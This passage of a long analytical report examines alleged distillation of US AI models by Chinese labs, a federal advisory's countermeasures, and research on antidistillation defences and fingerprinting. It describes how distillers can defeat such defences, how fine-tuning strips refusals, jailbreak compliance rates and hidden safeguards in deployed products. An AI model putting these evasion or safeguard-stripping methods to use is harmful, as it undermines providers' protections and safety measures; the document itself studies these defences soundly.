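This works out to about 340 trillion calculations per second per chip over the 2.664 million chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for pre-training. That is roughly a third of an H800's rated speed at 16-bit precision, which is a normal level of efficiency. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses a different method and gets a similar estimate of 2.5 million chip-hours. DeepSeek therefore doesn't seem to have used distillation to hide a much larger training run.

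The table estimates what the missing data would have cost at an illustrative price of $15 per million output tokens, leaving out the cheaper input tokens. The last column applies an 80% discount, the middle of the range that Uren reported for the grey market.

| Output tokens | Official price | Grey-market price | Official price as a share of $5.576 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | $45,000 | $9,000 | 0.8% |
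| 10 billion | $150,000 | $30,000 | 2.7% |
| 150 billion | $2.25 million | $450,000 | 40% |
| 400 billion | $6 million | $1.2 million | 108% |

DeepSeek fine-tuned V3 on 1.5 million examples. If an American model had written all of them, at 2,000 tokens each, they would have totaled three billion tokens. The two largest amounts are the ends of Lambert's range for Moonshot and MiniMax combined, more than a year later. Adding the price of distilled data would therefore hardly change V3's total cost.

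The agencies must mean something else by "true cost", presumably what the American companies spent to develop the models that were distilled. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. If DeepSeek could not have built its model without GPT-4's answers, $5.6 million understates the cost of building such a model from scratch.

But accounts of what a company spent don't normally include what its suppliers spent on research. For example, developers don't count the cost of writing Wikipedia as part of the cost of a language model, although they all train on it. The agencies' objection is a fair response to people who took $5.6 million as the whole cost of competing with OpenAI, as many did when R1 alarmed investors in January 2025. DeepSeek had already warned against that reading, and the costs it listed as excluded would make the figure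 too low even if it had never distilled anything. Epoch AI says that AI labs spend most of their computing budgets on experiments, so the excluded research probably cost DeepSeek far more than any data it bought.

The figure also doesn't cover R1, the model the agencies mention just before it. The supplement to the *Nature* paper puts the additional cost of training R1 from V3's base model at about $294,000, again at $2 per chip hour. Ten billion tokens at the official price would add about half that amount. The cost of distilled data could therefore be substantial compared with R1's reported cost but trivial compared with V3's.

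### Do a teacher's safeguards pass to the student?

Kratsios's April memo and Anthropic's reports both present distillation as a safety problem, but they make different claims. Kratsios wrote that distillers can "deliberately strip security protocols" from the resulting models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Anthropic says that Claude's safeguards "do not transfer" to those models, but gives no data for this in its September report.

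A student model can't learn some safeguards from another model's answers, because they aren't part of that model. For example, providers run separate programs that screen requests and answers, and they close the accounts of customers who seem dangerous. Claude does write its own refusals, so a student trained on enough of them would learn to refuse similar requests. But distillers have little reason to include refusals. A refusal contains no solution to a programming task, and any filter that keeps only successful answers will remove it.

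Training on harmless answers can also weaken safeguards that a student model already has. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on ordinary instruction data that wasn't meant to make them less safe. Both became more willing to answer harmful requests. One of the datasets, Alpaca, consisted of answers from an earlier OpenAI model, so this was a small case of distillation.

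Some research suggests that a teacher model can pass on traits that aren't visible in its answers. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a student model could pick up its teacher's preference for owls from training on nothing but lists of numbers the teacher had generated. The effect generally appeared only when both came from the same base model. Qwen and Claude have different base models, so Alibaba can't expect Qwen to pick up Claude's caution this way.

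Tests of finished Chinese models are less informative about the cause. In September 2025 CAISI reported that DeepSeek's updated R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek rated the safety of the original R1 as moderate, about level with GPT-4o, and better with an external filter. CAISI and DeepSeek each had an interest in the result, and they used different tests. But even if R1's safeguards were as weak as CAISI found, distillation needn't be the reason. Pre-training doesn't teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, so every developer has to add this behaviour, whether or not it distilled a rival's model.

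Anthropic's concern makes most sense as a claim that distillation can raise a model's abilities faster than safety work keeps up. A lab could collect Claude's refusals along with its solutions, but this would offer limited protection for an open-weight model such as K3, because anyone who downloads the parameters can remove the refusals with further training.

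## What does the advisory tell AI developers to do?

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend three "immediate actions" to US AI companies: detect and limit suspicious use, subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, and compare findings with other providers, cloud companies and aggregators. The advisory is voluntary, though MeriTalk quotes CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, as "strongly" urging companies to protect their platforms.

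The advisory also includes a longer list of mitigations from the MITRE ATLAS catalogue. SecureWorld mentions rate limiting, output obfuscation, red-teaming and access controls. Output obfuscation means returning less detail than the model could, such as a summary of its reasoning. Red-teaming means having friendly testers attack the system, in this case to find prompts that extract hidden reasoning before a distiller does. Access controls determine who can open an account and which models each account can use.

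A rate limit caps the number of requests an account can send in a given time, so a distiller needs more accounts to collect the same data. At its alleged peak, Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts. With a cap of 200 exchanges a day, it would have needed about 15,000 accounts. But the same cap would also block a programmer whose agent makes several hundred requests in one job.

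### The signals of distillation

The agencies name three usage patterns to monitor. One is the "subscription-to-usage ratio", which compares what a customer pays with what the customer consumes. Most subscribers stay far below their limits because they sleep and take time off, whereas a shared or resold account can run near its limits day and night. Several weeks at the limit are stronger evidence of sharing or resale than one busy day, but a single programmer can now produce the same pattern by leaving agents running overnight.

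Another sign of distillation is maximum use from an account's first day. A new business customer normally tries a few prompts, builds some software around the model and adds users over weeks or months. A distiller with a finished collection system needs only a working account, so a replacement can start at full speed. Heavy use from the first day could also come from a company that has just moved its product from a rival's model. The signal is much stronger if the new account starts minutes after the provider has banned an old one and the two accounts send the same kind of request.

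The agencies also want providers to look for "enterprise-scale throughput patterns", meaning more requests, in total or at once, than anyone but a large organisation would normally need. Such traffic is most suspicious when it contradicts what the customer said at registration. An account registered to a student, for example, shouldn't be processing a million documents a week, though a bank might.

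These signals all concern one account, so a distiller can weaken them by spreading requests over more accounts. SecureWorld says that the agencies want security teams to correlate timing and behaviour across pools of accounts. Software that balances the load leaves recognisable patterns, such as one account going quiet at its limit as another immediately takes over, or fifty accounts speeding up and slowing down together. A shared payment card also links accounts whose owners' names differ. However, legitimate accounts can share a card and a schedule too, as when a university buys 300 subscriptions for staff who take lunch at about the same time.

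A provider can look at the prompts too. By February Anthropic had built classifiers (programs that sort requests into categories) to detect attempts to get Claude to write out its reasoning, and "behavioral fingerprinting" systems to detect usage patterns typical of distillation. But the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) points out that distillation is dual-use, and the individual methods also have harmless uses. A company that tests its customer service bot every night may send thousands of nearly identical prompts and ask for an explanation of every answer. eSecurity Planet warns that large business workloads can produce some of the same signals, so volume alone can't establish malice.

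### Why most flagged accounts could be innocent

Even a good detector can be wrong about most of the accounts it flags, because distillers are rare. Suppose 1 account in 1,000 belongs to a distiller, and a detector catches 95% of distillers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Out of a million accounts, it would flag 950 of the 1,000 that belong to distillers and 9,990 of the other 999,000. Only 950 of the 10,940 flagged accounts, about 9%, would belong to distillers.

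In general, if $\pi$ is the share of accounts that belong to distillers, $s$ the share of distillers that the detector catches and $f$ the share of other accounts that it wrongly flags, then

$$P(\text{distiller} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}$$

These figures are assumptions, since no provider has published all three. One distiller in 1,000 accounts is not absurdly low, because a provider with 25 million accounts would then have 25,000 distillers' accounts, about as many as Anthropic attributed to Alibaba in June.

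The 9,990 innocent customers would mostly be software companies, people who run agents all day, and researchers who test models, because the signals pick out heavy, automated and repetitive use. These are some of a provider's most valuable customers. If the provider bans everyone the detector flags, it loses ten innocent customers for every distiller. If it secretly gives everyone flagged worse answers, innocent customers may build products or publish results based on those answers.

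The obvious improvement is to require more than one signal. The table shows the effect on the same million accounts.

| Rule for flagging an account | Distillers flagged | Others flagged | Distillers' share of flagged accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test that wrongly flags 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| One test that wrongly flags 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 49% |
| Two unrelated tests, each wrongly flagging 1% | 903 | 100 | 90% |
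| Two related tests, where 20% of the customers wrongly flagged by the first also fail the second | 903 | 1,998 | 31% |

A second test helps a lot if honest customers fail it for reasons unrelated to the first. But maximum use on the first day and enterprise-scale throughput measure nearly the same thing, and a busy start-up will show both. The last row is therefore closer to what a provider would get by combining the agencies' three usage patterns. A shared payment card or a prompt that tries to extract hidden reasoning should add more evidence, since heavy use alone doesn't cause either.

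Testing groups of accounts where distillers are more common also helps. If 1 in 50 accounts from a suspicious bulk registration belongs to a distiller, about 66% of the accounts the original test flags there will belong to distillers.

A provider can also vary its response with the strength of the evidence. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a two-stage system for detecting jailbreaks. A classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a more accurate one that uses more. Because the first stage escalates requests rather than refusing them, Anthropic can tolerate more false positives there without annoying users. In the distillation example, the first stage would flag 10,940 accounts, about 1% of the total, for closer examination. The provider might then respond to a weak match with a lower rate limit or a request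 for proof of identity, and ban the account or alter its answers only after several independent signs.

But a distiller may notice the early steps and switch accounts. In April, the policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the general problem was a trade-off between preventing misuse and keeping AI products easy to access. She said the leading US companies' efforts against misuse had so far had "mixed success".

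### Altering answers in secret

Second, the agencies recommend that developers change their models' answers. According to SecureWorld, they propose shallower reasoning, alternative but correct reasoning, and variations in style. None of these changes requires the model to give a wrong answer.

For example, a user might ask a model for code that finds the median of a list. With shallower reasoning, the model might give working code with a one-line explanation, so a student model would have fewer of the steps to learn from. With alternative reasoning, the model might use an unusual algorithm that gives the same result but generalises less well to other problems. Changes of style might vary the layout, vocabulary or order of the explanation between answers, which would make it harder for a student model to learn a consistent way of writing. An honest customer would hardly mind the changes of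 style and might not mind the unusual algorithm, but shallower reasoning would give them a worse product. Experiments would be needed to measure how much any of these changes hurts a student model.

The agencies don't want providers to tell suspected distillers that their accounts now get worse answers. A distiller who doesn't know may spend weeks collecting the affected data and training on it, instead of throwing it away and switching accounts. This is the main advantage over a ban, which a distiller notices immediately. Secrecy can fail, however, because the agencies say that the companies check their data for such countermeasures.

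Hsiao's *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (2026) says the agencies intend this treatment for "high-confidence malicious distillation requests". The advisory's executive summary recommends it more broadly, for "suspected malicious distillation attempts". The difference matters because, on the assumptions above, a provider that alters answers whenever one test flags an account will be wrong about 91% of the time, compared with about 10% if it waits until two unrelated tests flag it.

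#### Who should know

The agencies make an exception for safety researchers and outside evaluators, whom they want providers to inform of any changes. Their work can look a lot like distillation. An evaluator may send thousands of similar prompts at full speed from a new account, ask the model to explain its reasoning and try jailbreaks. If the provider secretly reduced the model's reasoning, the evaluator could conclude that the model can't help with, say, a cyberattack when the version other customers use can. Researchers who compare models would publish scores for a version that the provider doesn't officially sell.

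This exception works only for people the provider can identify. A government testing centre can arrange access in advance, but a graduate student with an ordinary account probably won't have done so. The provider also can't believe everyone who claims to be a researcher, because Anthropic has found that fraudsters exploit security research programmes to open accounts.

The Next Web objects that the agencies are asking private companies to degrade service for people "they suspect but have not proven anything against", who then have "no way to know". SecureWorld considers the practice defensible but notes that, because the agencies recommended it publicly, any heavy user can now wonder whether a disappointing answer was deliberate.

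There is a reasonable case for deceiving an actual distiller, since a company that opened accounts under false names to copy a product has little claim to honest service. The case for risking the same treatment of an innocent customer is much weaker, because that customer pays full price and can't appeal a decision they don't know about. Secrecy also makes the provider's mistakes harder to discover. When a provider wrongly bans people, some complain, and it learns something about its error rate. Customers who get slightly worse answers mostly won't complain, so the provider may go on believing that its detector is accurate.

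In June, three months before the advisory, Anthropic abandoned the invisible safeguards it had tried on Claude Fable 5. They applied to requests about developing frontier language models, a broader category than distillation. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, reproduced the company's explanation. Anthropic said visible safeguards would have taken longer to make robust because users can probe them for weaknesses. It could target invisible ones more narrowly and release the model sooner, with "very few false positives". Anthropic now called that choice "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. From then on, flagged requests would visibly go to the older Opus 4.8 model, and API customers would get a reason for each refusal. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of refusals altogether.

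The agencies' argument for secrecy is similar to the one Anthropic rejected. Anthropic was acting on the subject of a request, which any honest AI researcher might raise, while the agencies want providers to act on signs of an organised campaign. But the objection that customers should know about the safeguards that affect them applies to both. A provider could partly address this objection by stating in its terms that it may alter answers to suspected distillers, and by having an outside auditor check how often its suspicions are wrong. Customers would then know about the practice without individual suspects learning that they had been caught.

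### Sharing intelligence between competitors

The third recommendation addresses the fact that each company sees a different part of a campaign. A model developer sees only the requests to its own models, and a cloud company knows who pays but may not know that the prompts match ones seen elsewhere. Three providers might each have a slightly suspicious account but lack good grounds to act. The case becomes much stronger if they find that all three accounts are paid for with the same card and send the same unusual instructions.

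By February, well before the advisory, Anthropic was exchanging technical indicators with other labs and cloud providers. The most obvious channel for such sharing is the Frontier Model Forum. In March 2025 its members, which by then included Amazon and Meta as well as the four founders, announced an agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities in frontier AI. The members included the three largest American cloud companies but not xAI, the developer of Grok.

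Public reports are another channel. Anthropic's *threat intelligence report september 2026* (2026) says the company hopes other developers will "recognize similar patterns on their own platforms". But publication is slow. The campaign that OpenAI described on 30 September had begun in the first week of July, so a provider that relied on the report would have learned of it almost three months late. Companies also invent their own names for the groups they track, such as Anthropic's "Generative Threat Groups", which makes it harder to tell whether two reports concern the same people.

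SecureWorld mainly criticises the agencies for not specifying who should organise the sharing or what legal protection the companies would have. American industries often share information through an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), such as WaterISAC, which passed the advisory on to water utilities. The White House proposed an ISAC for AI in its July 2025 AI Action Plan. Trump's June 2026 memorandum also gave the NSA's AI Security Center a possible role through its partnerships with AI companies.

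#### Antitrust and privacy

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete with one another and with the companies they want to stop, so working together could raise antitrust concerns. Exchanging a list of suspicious network addresses is unlikely to be a problem. The US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information shouldn't raise such concerns. The legal risk increases if the companies agree on which customers to refuse, because a joint refusal to supply a rival can be an illegal boycott. It would increase further if they also exchanged prices or sales figures. It is probably safest for each company to receive the same evidence and decide separately what to do.

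The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies more explicitly. It exempts the sharing of "cyber threat indicators" from antitrust law and limits lawsuits over it. But its definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes conduct that "solely" violates a consumer's terms of service or licence. Campaigns that use stolen cards or API keys should qualify, but a pool of subscriptions that the lab paid for under its employees' real names might not. Congress let the law lapse for several weeks in autumn 2025 and then renewed it only for short periods, so it is a poor basis for a permanent system.

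Privacy limits how companies can share the most useful evidence. Payment details, network addresses and prompts can all identify people, and prompts may contain medical records or a company's source code. Before companies share indicators, the 2015 act requires them to remove personal information that isn't directly related to a threat.

Providers can expose less customer data by exchanging hashes, which are short codes computed from a piece of text. A hash is practically impossible to reverse if the text is long and unpredictable. The instruction that Alibaba allegedly added to every request would have the same hash at OpenAI as at Anthropic, so the companies could find a match without showing each other any customer's question. But changing one comma in the instruction would produce a completely different hash. Codes that still match after small edits have to preserve more information about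 the text, so they also reveal more about innocent customers.

### What the providers have adopted

Anthropic's February announcement already covered almost everything the agencies recommended in September. Besides detection and sharing, it mentioned stricter account checks and safeguards to make Claude's answers less useful for distillation "without degrading the experience for legitimate customers". The agencies were therefore largely endorsing the approach of one of the alleged victims, and may have taken some of their recommendations from its announcement.

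The measures that Anthropic announced in October mainly protect Claude's reasoning. Anthropic estimates that they reduce extraction by 90% to 99%, but this may overstate their effect because Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises. *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%* (杨, 2026) reports that Anthropic compared the system's robustness to that of the safeguards that stop Claude from helping to make biological weapons. Anthropic also said that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation.

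Anthropic puts the system's false-positive rate below 0.1%. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) adds that the classifiers can still block legitimate requests and that Anthropic may charge for them. If the rate is per account, fewer than one honest customer in a thousand is affected. If it is per request, an agent that makes 300 requests in a job would have up to a 26% chance of at least one wrongful block, assuming that the errors are independent. Customers can notice a blocked request, so blocking is much more transparent than secretly altering answers.

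OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November, describes a layered approach that combines model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. O'Shei gives two examples. When a model calls an outside tool, such as a calculator or database, it sends the tool text, and a distiller can try to get the model to include its hidden reasoning in that text. OpenAI now scans the text before the customer's software receives it. The API also discards earlier hidden reasoning if the customer edits a message that came before it, so a distiller can't easily change the context and ask the model to explain what it was thinking. Like Anthropic's October measures, these withhold reasoning without changing the final answer.

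Identity checks have also become stricter. Since April 2025, OpenAI has required organisations to verify themselves with a government-issued ID before using some of its most advanced models through the API, and each ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days. This limit hinders distillers more than the check itself, because it restricts how many accounts one recruited person can open.

Providers also close accounts in very large numbers. Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, almost eight times the 1.45 million it had reported for the previous six months. These totals cover every kind of violation. The tens of thousands of bans linked to distillation would be less than 1% of the 11.4 million.

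The cloud companies have disclosed much less, although their cooperation matters greatly. Amazon asks companies to describe their intended use before they first call Claude through Bedrock, but a distiller can easily invent a plausible answer. To check whether a customer's later use matches that description, Amazon would have to look more closely at prompts it has promised not to share with the model's developer.

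## Can altering a model's answers stop distillation?

To follow the agencies' advice, a provider has to make its answers less useful as training data without making them much worse for readers. Researchers have worked on this problem since at least 2025, mostly with small open-weight models and mathematics problems. Few studies have tested exactly what the agencies recommend, but the research is relevant to all three suggested alterations: shallower reasoning, unusual but correct reasoning, and changes of style.

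### Antidistillation sampling

When a model picks its next token, several candidates are often equally good. In *Antidistillation Sampling*, Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) showed how a provider can favour the candidates that would most harm a student model trained on its answers. The provider doesn't know which student a distiller will train, so it uses a small model of its own as a proxy.

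1. The provider chooses an ability to protect, such as mathematics, and a set of problems on which to measure the proxy's loss.
2. It computes the gradient of that loss, $g$, which is the direction in which a change to the proxy's parameters would increase the loss fastest.
3. It saves a second copy of the proxy, with the parameters moved a tiny distance $\epsilon$ in that direction. This copy is slightly worse at mathematics.
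4. Before the teacher writes each token, both copies compute a probability for every candidate. A candidate gets a positive score if it is more probable in the worse copy than in the original.
5. The provider adds these scores to the logarithms of the teacher's own probabilities and samples the next token from the result.

For a candidate token $x$, the score and the altered probability are

$$\hat\Delta(x) = \frac{\ln p_{\text{worse}}(x) - \ln p_{\text{proxy}}(x)}{\epsilon}, \qquad P(x) \propto \exp\left(\frac{\ln p_{\text{teacher}}(x)}{T} + \lambda\,\hat\Delta(x)\right)$$

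$T$ is the temperature, as before, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the alteration. At $\lambda = 0$ the teacher writes normally.

The method works because training on a token changes a student's parameters to make that token more probable. If the token is more probable in the worse copy, learning it should move the student partly towards that copy. The provider could check this directly by training the proxy on each candidate and measuring its loss again, but every step has tens of thousands of candidates. Computing the scores takes only two runs of a small model per token.

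Suppose that the teacher is explaining medians and has written "For four numbers, average the". The figures are invented, with $T = 1$.

| Next word | Teacher's probability | $\lambda\hat\Delta$ | Altered probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| middle | 0.60 | −0.5 | 0.34 |
| second | 0.35 | +0.5 | 0.54 |
| outer | 0.05 | +1.0 | 0.13 |

"Second" is harmless, since the sentence can continue with "and third". "Outer" is usually a mistake, and the teacher is now about two and a half times as likely to produce it. A long solution contains hundreds of such choices, so the alteration also makes the teacher somewhat less accurate.

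In Savani and colleagues' experiment, the teacher was a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, the proxy was a Qwen model and the student was a Llama model from Meta. The proxy and student came from different developers, so the provider doesn't need to guess the student's design. For comparison, the researchers made the teacher's answers worse by raising the temperature. The teacher's accuracy then had to fall to 20% before the student did worse than it had without distillation. Antidistillation sampling had the same effect on the student while the teacher still got 70% right.

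### Nine defences on three benchmarks

*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) compared simpler defences that change an answer after the model has written it. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen teacher answered 10,000 prompts: 3,000 in mathematics, 3,000 in programming and 4,000 open-ended. Jiang applied each defence to these same answers and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student on each altered set. The tests were 500 competition problems (MATH-500), 164 programming tasks (HumanEval+) and 80 conversations that another model graded out of 10 (MT-Bench). The last column of the table gives the average proportional drop in the teacher's own scores, which shows how much each defence worsens answers for honest users.

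| Defence | Student: mathematics | Student: programming | Student: conversation | Cost to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | – |
| Light paraphrasing | 66.0% | 92.7% | 8.08 | 3.0% |
| Medium paraphrasing | 63.4% | 90.9% | 8.24 | 3.4% |
| Strong paraphrasing | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 7.0% |
| 5% wrong answers | 66.6% | 91.5% | 7.84 | 1.7% |
| 15% wrong answers | 65.6% | 89.0% | 7.75 | 5.2% |
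| 30% wrong answers | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 9.8% |
| Working removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 31.1% |
| Answers cut at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 4.6% |
| Answers cut at 1,024 tokens | 67.4% | 89.0% | 8.11 | 1.4% |

Paraphrasing hardly affected the student, and the strongest version slightly improved its mathematics. It did introduce errors into the teacher's code. Jiang suggests that a correct answer remains useful as training data as long as its meaning stays the same, but calls this an observation from one set of experiments, not a proof. Replacing 30% of the answers with wrong ones lowered the teacher's mathematics score by about 24%, while the student lost just over a point.

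Removing the working was the only change that had a large effect, and it also cut the teacher's own mathematics score from 78.4% to 12.6%. This drop is odd, because deleting the working from a finished solution shouldn't change the result. Presumably the deletion often removed or garbled the final answer too. If so, the student trained on damaged answers, and the working matters less than the student's fall to 31.4% suggests. Customers of Claude and GPT don't get less accurate answers when the working is hidden, since those models finish their reasoning before the provider hides it.

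No defence pushed the student's programming score on HumanEval+ below 89%. This is discouraging for the agencies, who say that most of the six companies wanted programming ability. But HumanEval+ tests short functions, and the result might be different for long jobs with software tools. The defences may also have had little to prevent, because distillation may have made the student worse at mathematics even with no defence. Alibaba reported that, before any of Jiang's training, this student scored 75.5% on the larger test from which MATH-500 comes.

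Rewriting does more damage when the provider designs it for that purpose. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) rewrote finished reasoning to make it bad training material. This cut a student model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro to about 10%, which is close to random guessing because this test of general knowledge has up to ten options per question. A version that swapped only 30 tokens had a limited effect.

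### How the verdict depends on the distiller

All these tests assume a passive distiller, who asks each question once and trains on whatever comes back. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, argue that nobody can say whether a defence works without first specifying the attacker. The group, from ETH Zurich, uses three measures:

- The query budget, $Q$, is the total number of requests that the distiller can make.
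- The data budget, $D$, is the number of different prompts that the distiller has.
- The interface profile, $P$, covers what the API lets a customer send, how the provider processes the model's output, and what it returns.

Good new prompts are hard to produce, while repeating an old one takes only another request. Earlier researchers had mostly treated $Q$ and $D$ as the same number despite this difference. The distiller's work on its own computers isn't counted, because the provider can't limit it.

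Libon and colleagues repeated the test of antidistillation sampling with the same three models and 5,231 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K collection. They focused on five strengths of the method at which the teacher kept at least 70% accuracy. In this range, they put the original trade-off at roughly a 40% loss of accuracy for the student and 20% for the teacher. Their conclusion about the method then depended on the distiller's resources.

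| What the distiller can do | Effect of the defence on the student |
|---|---|
| Ask once per prompt and train on the raw answers | Large loss; at the higher strengths, the student does worse than with no distillation |
| Ask the same number of times and clean up the text | Smaller loss; the student does better than with no distillation at every strength |
| Make at least twice as many requests as it has prompts | Almost none at the three lowest strengths |
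| Make as many requests as an honest user would need | Almost none at the higher strengths |
| Make extra requests and use one more input option | Almost none at any strength |

The fourth row is especially awkward for a provider. If the altered teacher solves a problem half the time, an honest user who needs the right answer must ask twice on average. A distiller can do the same and keep the correct solutions. A defence that hurts users more also forces the provider to accept more repeated requests as normal.

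Some APIs offer the input option in the last row, but Anthropic has removed it from recent Claude models. Libon and colleagues worry that a provider could deploy a defence behind an API that undoes it, then stop looking for something better. Policymakers could make the same mistake if they took a good result against a passive distiller as proof that a defence works.

Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues (2026), in *The Distillation Game*, weakened the leading defences without any extra requests by having the student give more weight to the answers from which it could learn most. This raised the student's accuracy by roughly 50% compared with treating all answers alike. They also proposed a defence that takes less computation, because it combines the teacher's probabilities with a proxy's and needs no gradients. They want researchers to report together how much an adapting student learns, how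 much computation the defence takes, and how good the reasoning remains.

### When reinforcement learning follows

A serious lab would also use reinforcement learning after distillation, but earlier tests of these defences left out that step. Javaheri and colleagues applied antidistillation sampling at several strengths, trained two small students on the resulting answers, and then trained them further with reinforcement learning. The table shows average accuracy on three mathematics tests. The Qwen student has half a billion parameters and the Llama student has 3 billion.

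| Teacher's answers | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (no distillation) | 24.3% | 40.3% | 12.1% | 24.3% |
| Unaltered | 38.0% | 40.6% | 18.5% | 27.9% |
| Altered, teacher 10% worse | 34.9% | 40.8% | 17.1% | 22.3% |
| Altered, teacher 30% worse | 30.7% | 41.3% | 14.0% | 21.4% |
| Altered, teacher 86% worse | 13.1% | 34.3% | – | – |

For the Qwen student, reinforcement learning removed the damage from the two milder alterations. But it also removed nearly all of the benefit of distillation, since a student that had never seen the teacher's answers reached 40.3%. That left almost no benefit for the defence to block. The results on Minerva Math, one of the harder tests, are more informative. Distillation still added 2.5 points there after reinforcement learning, and students trained on mildly altered data kept nearly all of that gain.

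The Llama student is a counterexample. With altered answers, it ended up below the 24.3% it reached without distillation. Javaheri and colleagues suspect that it had a worse teacher, and they consider even a 10% loss too much to impose on customers. The loss may well be too high for general use, but two students with opposite results are not enough to conclude that reinforcement learning generally defeats this defence.

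### Hidden and summarised reasoning

Javaheri and colleagues make a stronger case against summaries, the defence that the major providers already use. They had a small model reconstruct approximate reasoning from summaries and final answers, then trained a Llama student on the result. After reinforcement learning, the student did about as well on the harder mathematics tests as one trained on the full reasoning. The result held for both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. When the small model wrote the reasoning without the summaries, the student gained nothing, so the useful information must have come from Claude and GPT.

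These problems were probably too easy to show what a summary can protect. Claude's hidden reasoning had a median length of only 175 tokens, which leaves a summary little to omit, while a long programming job can involve many thousands. In OpenAI's test on programming and security tasks, exact reasoning kept its advantage over summaries after a light round of reinforcement learning. Summaries therefore probably protect more in the work that distillers most want to copy, but the Oxford-led experiments are a good reason not to rely on summaries alone.

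Anthropic has also tried altering other parts of the session record. Libon and colleagues cite an analysis of Claude Code's source code, which leaked in March 2026. The analysis found a feature that silently adds descriptions of non-existent tools to the model's instructions. A student model trained on records of these sessions could learn to call tools that its users don't have.

### Making altered reasoning hard to notice

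Altering a model's answers works best if the distiller doesn't notice, but antidistillation sampling often leaves obvious signs. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026) found about 600 repeated tokens in the average altered solution and classed about 59% of the text as having no meaningful content. They also measured a much greater loss of accuracy for users than Libon and colleagues did. At a strength close to the one at which Libon and colleagues still found 70% accuracy, the same teacher's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 88.9% to 26.5%. Hartman and colleagues were promoting a rival method, but a gap this large suggests that the loss of accuracy depends heavily on how a provider sets up the system.

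Their method, TARS, deletes whole sentences from the teacher's finished reasoning. It uses the teacher's attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text, to find the sentences that most influence later steps. It first removes those that express uncertainty, plan the next step or check the work. In the earlier median example, it might delete the line about finding out which lists fail but keep the calculation. The final answer stays the same because the teacher has already produced it.

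Students learned less as the number of deleted sentences rose. Asking the same question several times and keeping the longest answer didn't help the distiller. But the deletions were hard to notice only when there were few. A model that judged the writing gave solutions to school problems an average score of 4.89 when unaltered, 4.68 with up to five sentences removed, and 1.06 with up to thirty removed. Altered solutions also had higher perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a language model. By this measure, TARS was easier to detect than antidistillation sampling.

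TARS has another drawback that a readability score doesn't measure. Many customers read a model's reasoning to decide whether to trust the answer, and TARS first removes the sentences in which the model doubts itself or finds a mistake. These customers would see more confident reasoning than the model produced. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) makes a related criticism of tests that measure only the teacher's accuracy, since correct answers don't guarantee fluent or usable reasoning.

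### Fingerprints

A provider can instead allow the distillation and try to prove it afterwards. In one common watermarking scheme, a secret key and the last few tokens determine a "green list" at each step, made up of a fixed share $\gamma$ of the vocabulary. The provider makes green tokens slightly more likely. A student model trained on enough of this text learns a weaker form of the same bias.

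To test a suspect model, the provider gives it $n$ different pieces of text and measures $g$, the average probability that its next token is green. If the model's outputs are independent of the key, $g$ should be close to $\gamma$. The probability of getting a higher value of $g$ by chance is at most

$$p = \exp\big(-2n(g-\gamma)^2\big)$$

Suppose that half of all tokens are green and the suspect model chooses them 51% of the time. With 10,000 pieces of text, $p$ is about 0.14, which is almost no evidence. With 100,000, $p$ is about two in a billion.

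It is hard to make the preference strong enough for a student to inherit without spoiling the teacher's answers. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey et al., 2026) adapts antidistillation sampling for this purpose. A proxy again stands in for the unknown student, but the scores now favour tokens that would teach it to prefer the green list. These are mostly green tokens to which the proxy already assigns a high probability. At the same teacher accuracy on school mathematics, the method lowered $p$ from 0.09 to 0.01. It also did better than the standard watermark on dialogue and programming. The test works on open-weight models, whose probabilities anyone can read, and on closed models, using samples of their output.

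A $p$ of 0.01 would be too weak for a public accusation, since a provider that tested a hundred innocent models would expect about one to test positive. A larger test could provide much better evidence, of a kind the agencies haven't published, but it still wouldn't show who collected the answers. A lab could have bought them from a reseller or picked them up from public web pages. Using a separate key for suspected accounts would help narrow down the source. Rephrasing the text can also weaken a watermark, so a negative result doesn't rule out distillation. By the time a provider can run the test, the student model already exists, and thousands of people may have downloaded it.

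### Which alterations are worth making

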